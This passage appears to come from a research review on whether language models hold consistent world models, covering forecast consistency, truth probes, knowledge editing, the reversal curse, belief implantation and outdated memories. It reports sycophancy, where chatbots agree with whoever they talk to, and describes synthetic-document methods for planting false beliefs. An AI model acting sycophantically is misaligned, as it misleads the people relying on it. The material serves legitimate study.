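Paleka and colleagues counted a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure. By this standard, o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation rule on more than half of the pairs. Its average violation of that rule was about 0.07, equivalent to giving both a claim and its negation a 63% chance.

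They then compared the violations with accuracy, using questions from prediction websites and questions written from news articles. They measured forecasting error by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that violations tracked forecasting errors perfectly. The third column shows whether a forecaster could pass by answering 50% to everything.

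| Rule | Requirement | Does "always 50%" pass? | Correlation with error (websites) | Correlation with error (news) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
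| Chained conditional | The same rule for three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The conditional rules were the best guide to accuracy. One likely reason is that a forecaster can't satisfy them by giving vague answers. If it answers 50% to every question, the left side of the conditional rule is 0.25 and the right side is 0.5. A forecaster that satisfies these rules on many questions must have worked out something about how the events are related.

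Some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. To see whether consistency itself improves forecasts, Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers to fit one or two of the rules. The adjusted forecasts followed those rules better, but they weren't reliably more accurate or more consistent with the other rules. This isn't surprising, because when two forecasts that should add up to 100% add up to 110%, you can't tell from the total which one is too high.

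Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, found that making a system's answers agree can do serious damage. He tested two systems that sort short messages into categories: Jev, a commercial service, and Laya, a model with about 421 million parameters. Each system chose directly among specific requests, and separately chose a broad area and then a request within each area. If a system gives travel requests a total of 70% when it chooses directly but gives the area "travel" only 45%, it would have to move 25% of its probability to make the two answers match. On average, Jev would have had to move 22% to 35% of its probability, depending on the dataset, and Laya 42% to 69%.

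Joy then multiplied the probability of each area by the probability of each request within it. The resulting probabilities agreed exactly with the broad-area answers. On a set with 150 possible requests, using these probabilities instead of the direct answers lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. These systems are not frontier chatbots, and some of the disagreement among Laya's answers may come from software that adjusts its confidence to the number of options. But the opposite results illustrate that, in general, making a system's conflicting answers agree helps only if the better answers are kept.

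### A different picture for each listener

A model could pass all these tests and still give different people different pictures of the world if it is prone to *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to. Suppose a landlord and a tenant separately ask a chatbot who must pay for a broken boiler. Each makes clear that they think the other should pay, and the chatbot agrees with both. Each conversation is consistent, so the two would have to compare the chatbot's answers to detect the problem.

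A model's answers to different people can differ for good reasons. A landlord might mention a clause in the lease that a tenant left out, and a child needs a simpler explanation than a plumber. To detect sycophancy, a tester has to keep the facts the same and change only the opinion the user expresses.

Canavan and colleagues did something similar with school maths problems. They gave a language model one correct and one incorrect solution, and the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of them. They picked that solution at random, so the character's opinion contained no information about which was right. They then tried several methods of getting the correct answer from the model, some by prompting it and some by reading its internal activity. Including the character's opinion made these methods perform worse, and it had a larger effect than extra punctuation or a change of tense.

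The model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and dates from 2024, so we can't infer from the result how sycophantic current chatbots are. It also hadn't been trained as a chatbot. Training on user approval is a common explanation for sycophancy, but an irrelevant opinion affected this model without any such training.

Sycophancy is a particular problem for the sharing claim, the idea that people should be able to recognise and relate to a machine's model of the world. The landlord and the tenant each recognise the chatbot's picture as their own and may take this as a sign that it understands the situation. The chatbot might even have a stable, accurate view of who should pay but not state it. To find out, we would have to look for what the model represents as true, regardless of what it tells people.

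### Searching for truth inside a network

If a model answers "yes" both to a claim and to its denial, exactly one of the two answers is wrong. A model that does this on 20% of such pairs therefore gets at least 10% of its answers wrong. But a model that never contradicts itself on such pairs could be right about all of them or wrong about all of them.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, nevertheless tried to use consistency to find truth. They reasoned that a network's representation of truth must be logically consistent, and that few of its other features would be. Their method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and feeds the network two versions, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". It records the network's internal activity for each version as a list of numbers, then subtracts the average for all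 versions with the same answer, so that the last word doesn't dominate. It then looks for a direction, which is a way of weighting the numbers and adding them up to get a probability that a statement is true.

Let *p*₊ be this probability for the "yes" version and *p*₋ for the "no" version. The method adjusts the weights to make the following penalty as small as possible on average:

(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

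The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. By itself it would allow 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Two probabilities of 0.5 give a total penalty of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give only 0.05, even though they add up to 1.1.

This calculation uses no human answers. Burns and colleagues still got 71.2% of answers right on average, compared with 67.2% from asking the models directly and 83.7% from a similar method that learned from correct answers. To mislead the models, they also put wrongly answered questions before the real ones. One model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, but the method's accuracy on that model didn't fall.

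The penalty doesn't reveal which end of the direction means "true". If we swap *p*₊ and *p*₋ for every question, the penalty stays exactly the same. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, though they suggest that statements joined by "and" could settle the matter in principle. (A claim such as "cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" can't be true unless both parts are, so joined statements should be true less often.)

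### Other features are consistent too

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem extends far beyond swapping true and false. Any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, can satisfy the method perfectly. If *p*₊ is 1 and *p*₋ is 0 for questions with the property, and the reverse for questions without it, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and are never indecisive, so the penalty is zero.

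The theorem shows only that such solutions exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether the method finds them. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative. Accuracy fell to chance, and in many runs the method instead separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews perfectly.

Random words like these rarely appear in real data, so they next added a sentence saying whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The method learned to predict Alice's opinion. In a subtler version, the prompt said that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. In nearly half of the runs, the method then gave Alice's answer to new questions about companies, although the prompt hadn't included her answers to those questions.

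They also found that Burns's method made much the same predictions as a standard technique that finds the largest source of variation in the data and ignores consistency. So the consistency requirement may have contributed little to the original success.

One response is to test for logical relations besides negation. That should exclude "Banana", which has no logical relation to anything. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would exclude Alice's opinions, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from keeping track of what political groups, superstitious people and celebrities believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be fairly consistent. Burns has suggested that there may be few enough such sets for people to list them and pick out the model's own beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues expect far too many. They admit, however, that their experiments don't prove that the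 method found Alice's beliefs. It may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

### Labels that support one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced a more successful method in 2025, called *internal coherence maximization*. It has a model label a whole set of statements as true or false and looks for labels that fit together. Its score for a set of labels is

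*U* = α*P* − *I*

where *I* counts contradictions, α sets the balance between the two terms, and *P* measures *mutual predictability*: how confidently the model can predict each label from all the others. (It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the labels.) So *I* measures only consistency, while *P* measures mutual support.

Suppose the model has to decide whether honesty or lying is more harmless, and whether writing correct code or cheating on a program's tests is more harmless:

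| Labels | Consistent? | Mutually predictable? |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty and lying are each more harmless than the other | No | – |
| Honesty and cheating are more harmless | Yes | No |
| Lying and cheating are more harmless | Yes | Less than the row below |
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | Yes | Most |

Logic alone doesn't favor any of the last three rows. The fourth row is selected because the model has learned from human writing what "harmless" means and gives that row's labels the highest joint probability. This also distinguishes "true" from "false", which Burns's method couldn't do by itself.

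No computer could try every combination of labels for thousands of statements, so the method starts with about eight random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradictions this causes, and usually keeps the change only if the score improves. The method did only moderately worse when all the initial labels were wrong.

On questions designed to catch common misconceptions, a model trained on these labels reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for one trained on the correct answers. On checking maths solutions, the figures were 77.0% and 78.1%. Given one blog post by a man and one by a woman, the method identified the man's about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human judges. The researchers also used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which matched one trained on human judgments on average but was worse at maths and coding.

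The contradiction count mattered less than you might expect from the method's name. It used very simple rules, such as "two different answers can't both be true", and removing them made results only moderately worse on the misconception questions. The rules were crucial when the model had to choose the better of two replies. Without them, it nearly always gave every statement the same label, a result that is highly predictable but useless. The researchers concluded that mutual predictability was the main reason the method worked.

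### When coherent labels are wrong

To show where the method fails, the same researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. They gave a model pairs of poems, only one of which contained the word "sun", and told it to judge which was better. The method did no better than chance. "Prefer poems about the sun" is a coherent rule, but the model did not associate the sun with a poem's quality, so the labels followed the model's existing standard for good poems instead.

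The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. Anthropic lists this as one of the method's two main limitations. The other is that the method needs many labelled examples, and long inputs leave too little room for them.

A prominent but irrelevant concept causes the opposite problem. Most of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested sorted political statements by leaning instead of factual correctness. For most of their tests, they replaced internal coherence maximization with a method that needs less computation and repeatedly labels the data, using its previous labels as examples. They report that Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, had found this method's labels about as accurate as those from internal coherence maximization. Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with statements of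 political values, which have no agreed true or false answer. A good method should have been confident about the maths and unsure about the values, but none did this reliably.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for both the successes and the failures. It defines coherence as the probability a pretrained model assigns to a set of its answers taken together, and argues that several methods of self-improvement, including internal coherence maximization, exactly or approximately maximize it. It proves that this works when the model's initial expectations approximate the process that produced the data well. For example, a model that has learned mostly accurate things about arithmetic can use them to correct its occasional mistakes, but if its expectations about a subject are systematically wrong, its most coherent answers will be wrong too.

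Researchers can check a model's expectations about arithmetic by comparing its answers against known answers. They can't do this for questions nobody can answer, where they would most like to rely on coherence. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* therefore still has people check whether the model has understood an instruction the way they meant it, for example with help from other AI systems.

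## Do language models fit new information into what they already hold?

Comparing a model's answers with one another can show whether its picture of the world is consistent at one moment, but the consistency claim is about what happens when the model receives new information. People can give a language model new information in three ways. They can put it in the *prompt* (the text the model reads before answering), train the model further on documents that contain it, or directly edit the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

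By all three routes, models often take in new information without removing the old beliefs it contradicts. Which of the two they use then depends on how a question is worded. They do better when thousands of documents spell out what the new information implies, or when someone asks them directly whether an old belief still holds.

### Moving the Space Needle

Researchers who edit networks have often tried to change the location a network gives for the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. A typical method treats a table of weights as a list of keys and values. An engineer runs the network on a sentence about the tower and records the network's internal activity at the end of the words "Space Needle", which serves as the key. She then changes the table so that the key leads to "London" instead of "Seattle".

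Many other answers should now change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called these further changes *ripple effects* and built a test for them with six kinds of question. For the Space Needle, they might look like this:

| What the question tests | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logical consequences | Is the Space Needle one of London's landmarks? | Yes |
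| Combining the edit with facts about the new city | Which river runs through the Space Needle's city? | The Thames |
| Reaching the tower through another fact | Where is the famous tower from the 1962 World's Fair? | London |
| Other names for the tower | Where is the Seattle Space Needle? | London, awkwardly |
| Keeping other facts of the same kind | Is Tower Bridge in London? | Still yes |
| Keeping other facts about the tower | How tall is the Space Needle? | Still 184 metres |

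Cohen and colleagues found that the prominent editing methods of the time often failed to make the related changes. Scores on this test need care because they cover only the edits that worked in the first place. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tried 100 edits under several conditions, and between 18 and 99 of them worked, depending on the condition, so the scores covered different sets of facts.

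It can also be hard to say what the right answers are. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates the test with the musician Prince. If an engineer edits a model to give Prince a new sibling, the answer to "What is the profession of Prince's sibling?" should change, but the name of his mother should not. Yet siblings normally share a parent, so if a stranger becomes Prince's brother, one of them probably needs a different mother or father, and the edit doesn't determine which one.

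### What should follow from an edit?

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this sort of difficulty is unavoidable, because editing a model is belief revision and so raises problems that philosophers haven't solved. Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Logic alone doesn't determine which, just as it didn't determine which of her beliefs the traveller at the harbour should drop.

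An edit also consists of a bare sentence without any context. A person who heard that the Space Needle was in London would want to know who said so, and whether somebody had moved the tower or built a second one, and she might well refuse to believe it. Researchers usually count such a refusal from a model as a failure. Hase and colleagues point out that we want a model to accept any correction from its developers and also to resist false claims from strangers, and that these goals are incompatible.

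They also doubt that language models have beliefs that an edit could revise. A model that has learned from millions of authors may represent what each sort of author would say without holding any single view of its own, in which case it is unclear whose belief the edit changes. Ordinary training also does little to teach a network how to revise beliefs, because the text it learns to predict stays fixed. A few more steps of the same training on one new sentence may simply make that sentence more likely.

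To measure how far an edited model falls short, Hase and colleagues generated a world in which the right answers were beyond dispute. They based it on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and trained a small network (83 million parameters) on 204 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about it. Some facts in this world make others more likely. For example, where people studied affects what they probably do for a living.

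An ideal Bayesian reasoner, which here amounts to careful counting, gave the standard for comparison. To work out somebody's probable occupation, it considers each place she might have studied:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

Suppose 60% of people who went to one university are politicians, compared with 5% of people who went to another. If new evidence makes it 95% likely that a woman went to the first and 5% likely that she went to the second, the probability that she is a politician is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 57%.

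The researchers then edited the network by training it briefly on a new fact, and compared its answers with the Bayesian ones. In one case they changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied, which in this invented world should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The network learned the new school but not the new occupation. It didn't even assign a high probability to the statement that the new sentence about her school "is true".

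This case was typical. When an edit should also have changed a second fact about the same person, the network always gave the new answer to the question it had been edited on. But its accuracy on the second fact fell from 97% to 1%, because it kept giving the old answer. The average error in its probabilities for these second facts rose from 0.34 to 0.59.

The network was tiny and had never properly learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, so a larger one might do better. But it had been trained on plenty of evidence that schools and occupations go together, and the edit barely reflected it.

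### Facts that run only one way

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported an early case where ordinary further training also failed, in that models trained on "A is B" don't learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the training text described invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always came first for some celebrities, and the description always came first for others. When prompted with the half that had come second in training, the model was no more likely to produce the correct first half than a random alternative.

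Later work showed that a network's ability to answer reversed questions depends a lot on how it learns. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) tested GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in text. GLM got about 80% of answers right on a task where Llama, which learns by predicting the next word, got none right. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their answers to reversed questions.

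These remedies may work by adding a second fact without connecting it to the first. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry found that a model learns to answer in reverse only if its training makes it predict the first item from the second. They found little sign that a single representation serves both directions. The model's internal activity looked more like two separate entries, similar to adding a row to the table in LOOK-UP, the program for falling objects.

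A model also has to learn which sentences not to reverse. If it reads that Ann is a dentist, it shouldn't name Ann whenever somebody asks for a dentist. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts a reversal as valid only when the original fact supports it.

### How deep does an implanted fact go?

A model can repeat a new fact without using it anywhere else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, proposed three criteria for what they call *belief depth*, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one from the model's original training:

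- Generality: the model uses the fact in related tasks, even several steps away from it.
- Robustness: the fact survives when the model scrutinises it or somebody argues against it.
- Internal representation: inside the network, the fact looks like things the model treats as true.

Researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from late 2024. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tried three methods. For the first, another AI model wrote 20 persuasive prompts and the researchers kept the best one. The second was AlphaEdit, a leading method for editing weights.

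The third was *synthetic document finetuning*. An AI model writes a detailed description of a world in which the fact is true, then about 40,000 documents from that world, such as news articles, textbook pages and academic papers. The researchers train the model on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

To test generality, they asked models for things like software for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models that had the fact in their prompt and models trained on the documents both applied it widely. Models edited with AlphaEdit often learned one aspect or consequence of a fact but didn't form a connected set of beliefs. So the failure that Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 persisted in a newer editing method, but training on documents largely avoided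 it.

The other two methods, prompting and training on documents, performed differently in the robustness tests. The researchers told each model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also had a second AI argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while models trained on the documents mostly defended it and tried to persuade the other AI. More time to think barely helped models reject the fact. A reasoning model switched sides in at most about 10% of its chains of thought. In one chain of thought, it recalled that recipes commonly say 350°F but still chose 450°F.

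For the third criterion, the researchers used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. A standard probe, which they had trained on ordinary true and false statements, usually classified the implanted falsehoods as true after either prompting or document training. Since prompted models drop their facts under pressure, passing this probe is weak evidence of deep belief. A stricter probe learned from examples of implanted falsehoods and had to recognise new ones. For models trained on documents, the results depended on how plausible the false fact was:

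| Kind of false fact | Example | When challenged | Did the strict probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly held | No, in every case |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed three of five |
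| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

The first row makes the result look a little better than it is, because the original model already found many of those events plausible. Detection also doesn't prove disbelief, because the synthetic documents used words for surprise more often than normal text does, and the probe may have picked up traces of that.

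The gravity example shows how a model can hold contradictory beliefs. After training, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a passage that stated it. This resembles David Lewis's fragments, with one belief used to solve problems and another to find errors.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that implanted beliefs might be role-play or hold only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues tested the first possibility by telling a model that had not been trained on a false fact to pretend it was true. The model did well on direct questions but badly when told to scrutinise its reasoning, so the trained models were probably not pretending. The gravity example supports the worry about context.

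These results are the best evidence that a language model can fit something new into its wider picture, but they fall well short of the consistency claim. A person can absorb a new fact from one sentence, whereas the model typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents before it consistently favored the false fact. Much of the work of connecting the fact to other information was also already done in the documents, since they came from a description that included the fact's background and implications. When the researchers trained models on paraphrases of that description instead of varied documents, the models still answered direct questions well but applied the fact much less elsewhere.

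Replacing the documents' invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them altogether, also made almost no difference to the strength of the belief. Sensible belief revision gives more weight to more credible sources, so this is a strange way to learn, even if the resulting beliefs are consistent with each other.

### One fact after another

Slocum and colleagues mostly implanted one fact per model, but a system that keeps learning has to absorb new facts without losing earlier ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on twenty invented facts, one at a time. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10°C. They asked the models for the fact itself and also asked questions that required using it, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay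 solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

When training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, models correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts after learning the twentieth. With 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, they correctly answered 46%. An unmodified model with the relevant fact in its prompt got 91% right, though under more lenient marking.

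In a second experiment, models learned one fact and then ten more. They kept 44% to 48% accuracy on the first fact if the later ones came with varied examples, but only 8% to 9% if the later ones came as repeated statements. Surprisingly, changing how the models had learned the first fact made no clear difference.

The researchers looked at cases in the repeated-statement condition where a model now failed every question about a fact it had learned earlier. Training had originally made the sentence stating that fact more probable, and in the median case 69% of this increase remained. So the new training had mainly cut off access to the old fact, without contradicting or erasing it. These were small models answering without step-by-step reasoning, and the results may not carry over to the largest systems.

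### Changing one's mind in a conversation

Most people give a chatbot new information through the prompt, which avoids retraining. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), when Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always mentioned where the fact had come from. Its internal activity also pointed towards words such as "false" and "wrong" more than it did when the fact was not in the prompt.

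Attributing a claim to the prompt is arguably better than believing it. "The prompt says that cakes bake at 450°F" and "cakes bake at 350°F" can both be true, just as a picture of the world can include a novel about vampires. But Sutradhar and Roger wanted test models that would accept such claims as their own knowledge, so they trained copies on documents about many false facts, with each fact stated in the prompt. They then tested the models on new facts. The share of answers that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 facts, and to 86% after training on 10,000. The models still gave up these beliefs under pressure more easily than beliefs from training on documents about a single fact, but single-fact training damaged models' ability to tell real things from invented ones.

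Users change their minds more often than they tell a model something false. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tests this with a simulated user who sets a task over several turns, proposes a change, and then either adopts or rejects it. Across eight models, an adopted change lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points compared with the same conversation without it, and a rejected change lowered it by 8.1 points. A rejected change leaves the task as it was, so a system that tracked which instructions still applied would lose no accuracy. Two recent models, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4, stayed at or above 85% on programming tasks in every version of the conversation, but losses were larger on database and maths tasks.

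*AFVE-Bench* (2026) examines a milder problem, in which a model makes a requested change but keeps referring to what it replaced. For example, a user might ask a model to turn a wedding speech into a retirement speech, and the new speech might open by saying that there is no wedding.

### Memories that should have expired

Assistants that remember their users across months face a harder version of the problem, because people rarely announce which of their earlier statements have become false. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 such cases. In one, a user says he cycles to work every day, and months later he says he has just broken his leg. The researchers buried the two conversations among unrelated ones, up to 150,000 tokens in all, and asked three kinds of question:

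- Does the user still cycle to work?
- Since the user rides a bike every day, can you write a maintenance plan for it?
- Can you suggest how I should commute this week?

In half the cases, the new information concerned the same thing as the old, such as the user's home city. In the other half, as with the broken leg, the old belief failed only as a consequence of the new one. Each cell below gives the share of correct responses for the first half, then the second:

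| System | Asked directly | Question assumes the old fact | Advice that depends on the new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest overall among the existing systems, at 55.2%. It could usually say that a belief was out of date, but still went along with that belief when a question was based on it. Stronger models have come out since this study, so current scores may be higher.

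The middle column may also be too harsh. A question that begins "since the user rides a bike every day" is the most recent information the model has, and the leg might have healed. The model should believe it under the rule in AGM belief revision that the newest information is always accepted. Some of the conflicts are debatable. In one, a user who lives in Portland finds a desert scorpion in his boot, and the model is supposed to conclude that he has moved, but he might be on holiday. These doubts don't explain the poor advice, though, because there the question contained no assumption and the model only had to use what it had read.

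Chao and colleagues looked for signs that models reconcile the two conversations before anyone asks about them. They measured how strongly two Qwen models drew on one passage when processing another. The models drew on both conversations when processing the question, but only weakly on the older conversation when processing the newer one. These results suggest that any reconciling happens when a question arrives, though the measure doesn't establish cause.

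Adding a separate memory program often made little difference. The best existing one, LightMem, stores notes from each conversation and retrieves the relevant ones later. When a new note arrived, LightMem's search found the outdated note 60.5% of the time, but it marked only 3.3% of the outdated notes it found for updating, so the rest stayed in memory with the new ones. Later retrieval can't be relied on to select the current note. *StaleBench* (2026) reports that search returns the old version of a fact 53% of the time, because the old and new versions match a question about equally well.

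Chao and colleagues therefore built a memory program, CUPMem, that reconciles its stored notes with new information when it arrives. It classifies each related note as still valid, out of date, replaced or uncertain, and also searches areas of the user's life that the change might affect indirectly. This is close to Doyle's truth maintenance system, except that a language model has to infer which notes depend on which.

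With GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It rejected outdated assumptions more than 75% of the time but gave suitable advice in only 32% of direct cases and 43% of indirect ones, so correcting the memory didn't guarantee that the model would use it. CUPMem can search for indirect effects because its designers listed the areas of a person's life in advance, and nobody has such a list for everything a language model has read.

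## How could a system be built to share a model with people?

Written notes that a program stores about its user have one advantage over a network's weights, which is that the user can read and correct them. Some designs for sharing a model with people extend this idea by keeping more of the system's information in a form people can inspect. Others train the network itself to use human concepts, or to give everyone the same answer.

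| Design | What people and the machine share | Who can check it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a record of what both sides of a conversation accept | The facts the conversation relies on | Engineers and the user | A proposal, and an experiment on what happens without such a record |
| Explain only the differences | Objects, their states and possible actions | The user, one disagreement at a time | One robot and 40 test cases |
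| Build a separate world model for inspection | Theories, or the terms of a safety rule | Experts, possibly with AI help | Mostly argument |
| Align concepts before values | The ideas behind people's choices | Experimenters who compare judgments | Simple mazes and 100 people |
| Train for the same answer whoever asks | The answer, but not necessarily a model | Anyone who compares answers | Tests on five language models |

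### What two speakers take for granted

Ann and Ben are driving to a wedding. Each has heard that the bridge is closed, and each thinks the other hasn't. The closure isn't yet part of their *common ground*, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker described as what people in a conversation take for granted and take one another to take for granted. Once Ann mentions the closure and Ben nods, they can talk about "the other route" without explaining why they need one. Common ground doesn't have to be true or even believed, since two people discussing a novel can take for granted that Dracula is a vampire.

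The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people build common ground. One person says something, and the other shows that they have understood by nodding, answering or carrying on. Both stop checking once they understand each other well enough for what they are doing. They also try to keep their combined effort low, so a speaker often gives a rough description first and improves it only if the listener looks puzzled.

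In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that an AI system needs an explicit and stable record of its common ground with its user. Suppose two people are waiting for Fred and one says, "He will come." "He" means Fred because he is the most prominent person in their common ground. If the other replies, "We'll set off then," "then" means the time of Fred's arrival, which the first remark made prominent. The record also has to include facts about minds, such as one speaker wanting to know where they are going.

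Worden holds that language models have no such record, only patterns of words learned from people who do. He thinks they make things up because nothing in the system establishes that a conversation is factual or which facts the two sides have agreed on. The claim that these models contain only word patterns is hard to reconcile with the experiment on Claude models. Replacing the internal pattern for France with the one for China changed the answers about capital, language and continent together. But a model can represent facts about France without keeping track of what it and its user have agreed on.

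Worden's remedy is a separate program that sits between the user and the language model. It would translate what both write into facts, compare these with the facts already in the record, and intervene when something conflicts or falls outside the subjects it is certified to handle. It would draw on a larger world model covering people as well as physical objects, because much of the harm an AI system can do depends on how people react to it. He admits that theories of society predict far less than theories of physics. A model built on them would have to allow for a wide range of outcomes, so it might block many harmless replies.

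### Can anyone have a theory of a network?

Worden wants engineers to write both the record and the world model in conventional software, because he thinks there can be no useful theory of a large neural network. He compares a network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, it might still fail on the next multiplication. We trust a pocket calculator because engineers understand its method and can prove that it works for every pair of numbers. For a network, Worden says, the only theory is the list of its billions of weights, and the only way to find out what the list implies is to run the network.

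This premise is too strong, because a complete description of a thing isn't always the useful one. People can predict far more about a gas from its temperature and pressure than from a list of every molecule's position. People have also proved general facts about small networks. In 2017, researchers at Stanford proved that networks of 300 neurons, designed to help drones avoid collisions, give the right sort of advice across ranges of situations.

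We can also use tests to draw conclusions about untested cases without any theory of the device. If a system passes 3,000 tests chosen at random from the situations it will meet, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about one in a thousand of those situations. This reasoning no longer holds when the situations change or somebody searches for failures. Balogh and Jelasity's best-trained chess networks almost always chose legal moves in ordinary games, but an opponent that searched for their weaknesses could often make them play an illegal one.

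So Worden is wrong that there can be no useful theory of networks, but nobody has a theory that would guarantee how a large language model behaves. A guarantee would also need a precise statement of what to prove, and "never mislead the user" is much harder to state precisely than "turn away from the other aircraft".

Worden's own design has a similar gap. The program can prove things only about the facts in its record, so it first has to translate ordinary language into facts correctly. If it wrongly takes "he" to mean Fred's brother, its proofs will be about the wrong man. Worden calls this translation a challenging research problem and suggests starting with a small range of subjects. As evidence that it can be done, he cites his earlier program, which models how a speaker and a listener keep their records consistent with each other. Cyc's engineers spent decades writing down common sense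 by hand, which gives some idea of how long the larger world model might take.

### Four tiles out of twenty-four

In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested how well a language model builds common ground without a separate record. They paired each of 40 people with GPT-4.1, OpenAI's 2025 model, to solve puzzles through written messages. One partner, the Helper, saw a target pattern made of four tiles. The other, the Worker, had 24 tiles, many of them similar, and had to recreate the pattern from the Helper's instructions. The people were split evenly between the two roles. In half of the pairs, the Helper could also see the Worker's progress.

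After a practice round, each pair did four puzzles that used the same four tiles in different arrangements. So a pair that settled on short names such as "the spiral" should have found each puzzle easier than the last.

Pairs recreated the pattern more often when the Helper could see the board, as pairs of people do in similar experiments. But they didn't become more accurate over the four puzzles. People shortened their descriptions to "the checkerboard", while GPT-4.1 kept writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern". People also did more of the adapting. The software numbered the tiles, and GPT-4.1 mentioned these numbers when it was the Worker. Some people began to give their instructions by number, even though they had to remember or look up which tile was which.

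When two people can't see each other's work, they usually make up for it by asking more questions, but with GPT-4.1 as the Worker, both partners made fewer clarifications and corrections when the Helper couldn't see the board. GPT-4.1 was not much better as a Helper. When one person asked it whether a move was right, it replied that it couldn't see their progress and moved on to the next step. Corrections didn't always last either. One person told it to turn a tile by 90 degrees and had to tell it again in the next puzzle.

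These results fit Worden's diagnosis, but they come from one model, which is well behind current ones. Each combination of role and view had just ten people, and the study didn't test pairs of people on the same puzzles for comparison. It also suggests two remedies that would take less work than Worden's. One is to let both partners see the board, so that neither has to rely on the other's account of it. The other is to train models to do more of this checking and clarifying. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models trained this way worked better with people.

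### Explaining only the difference

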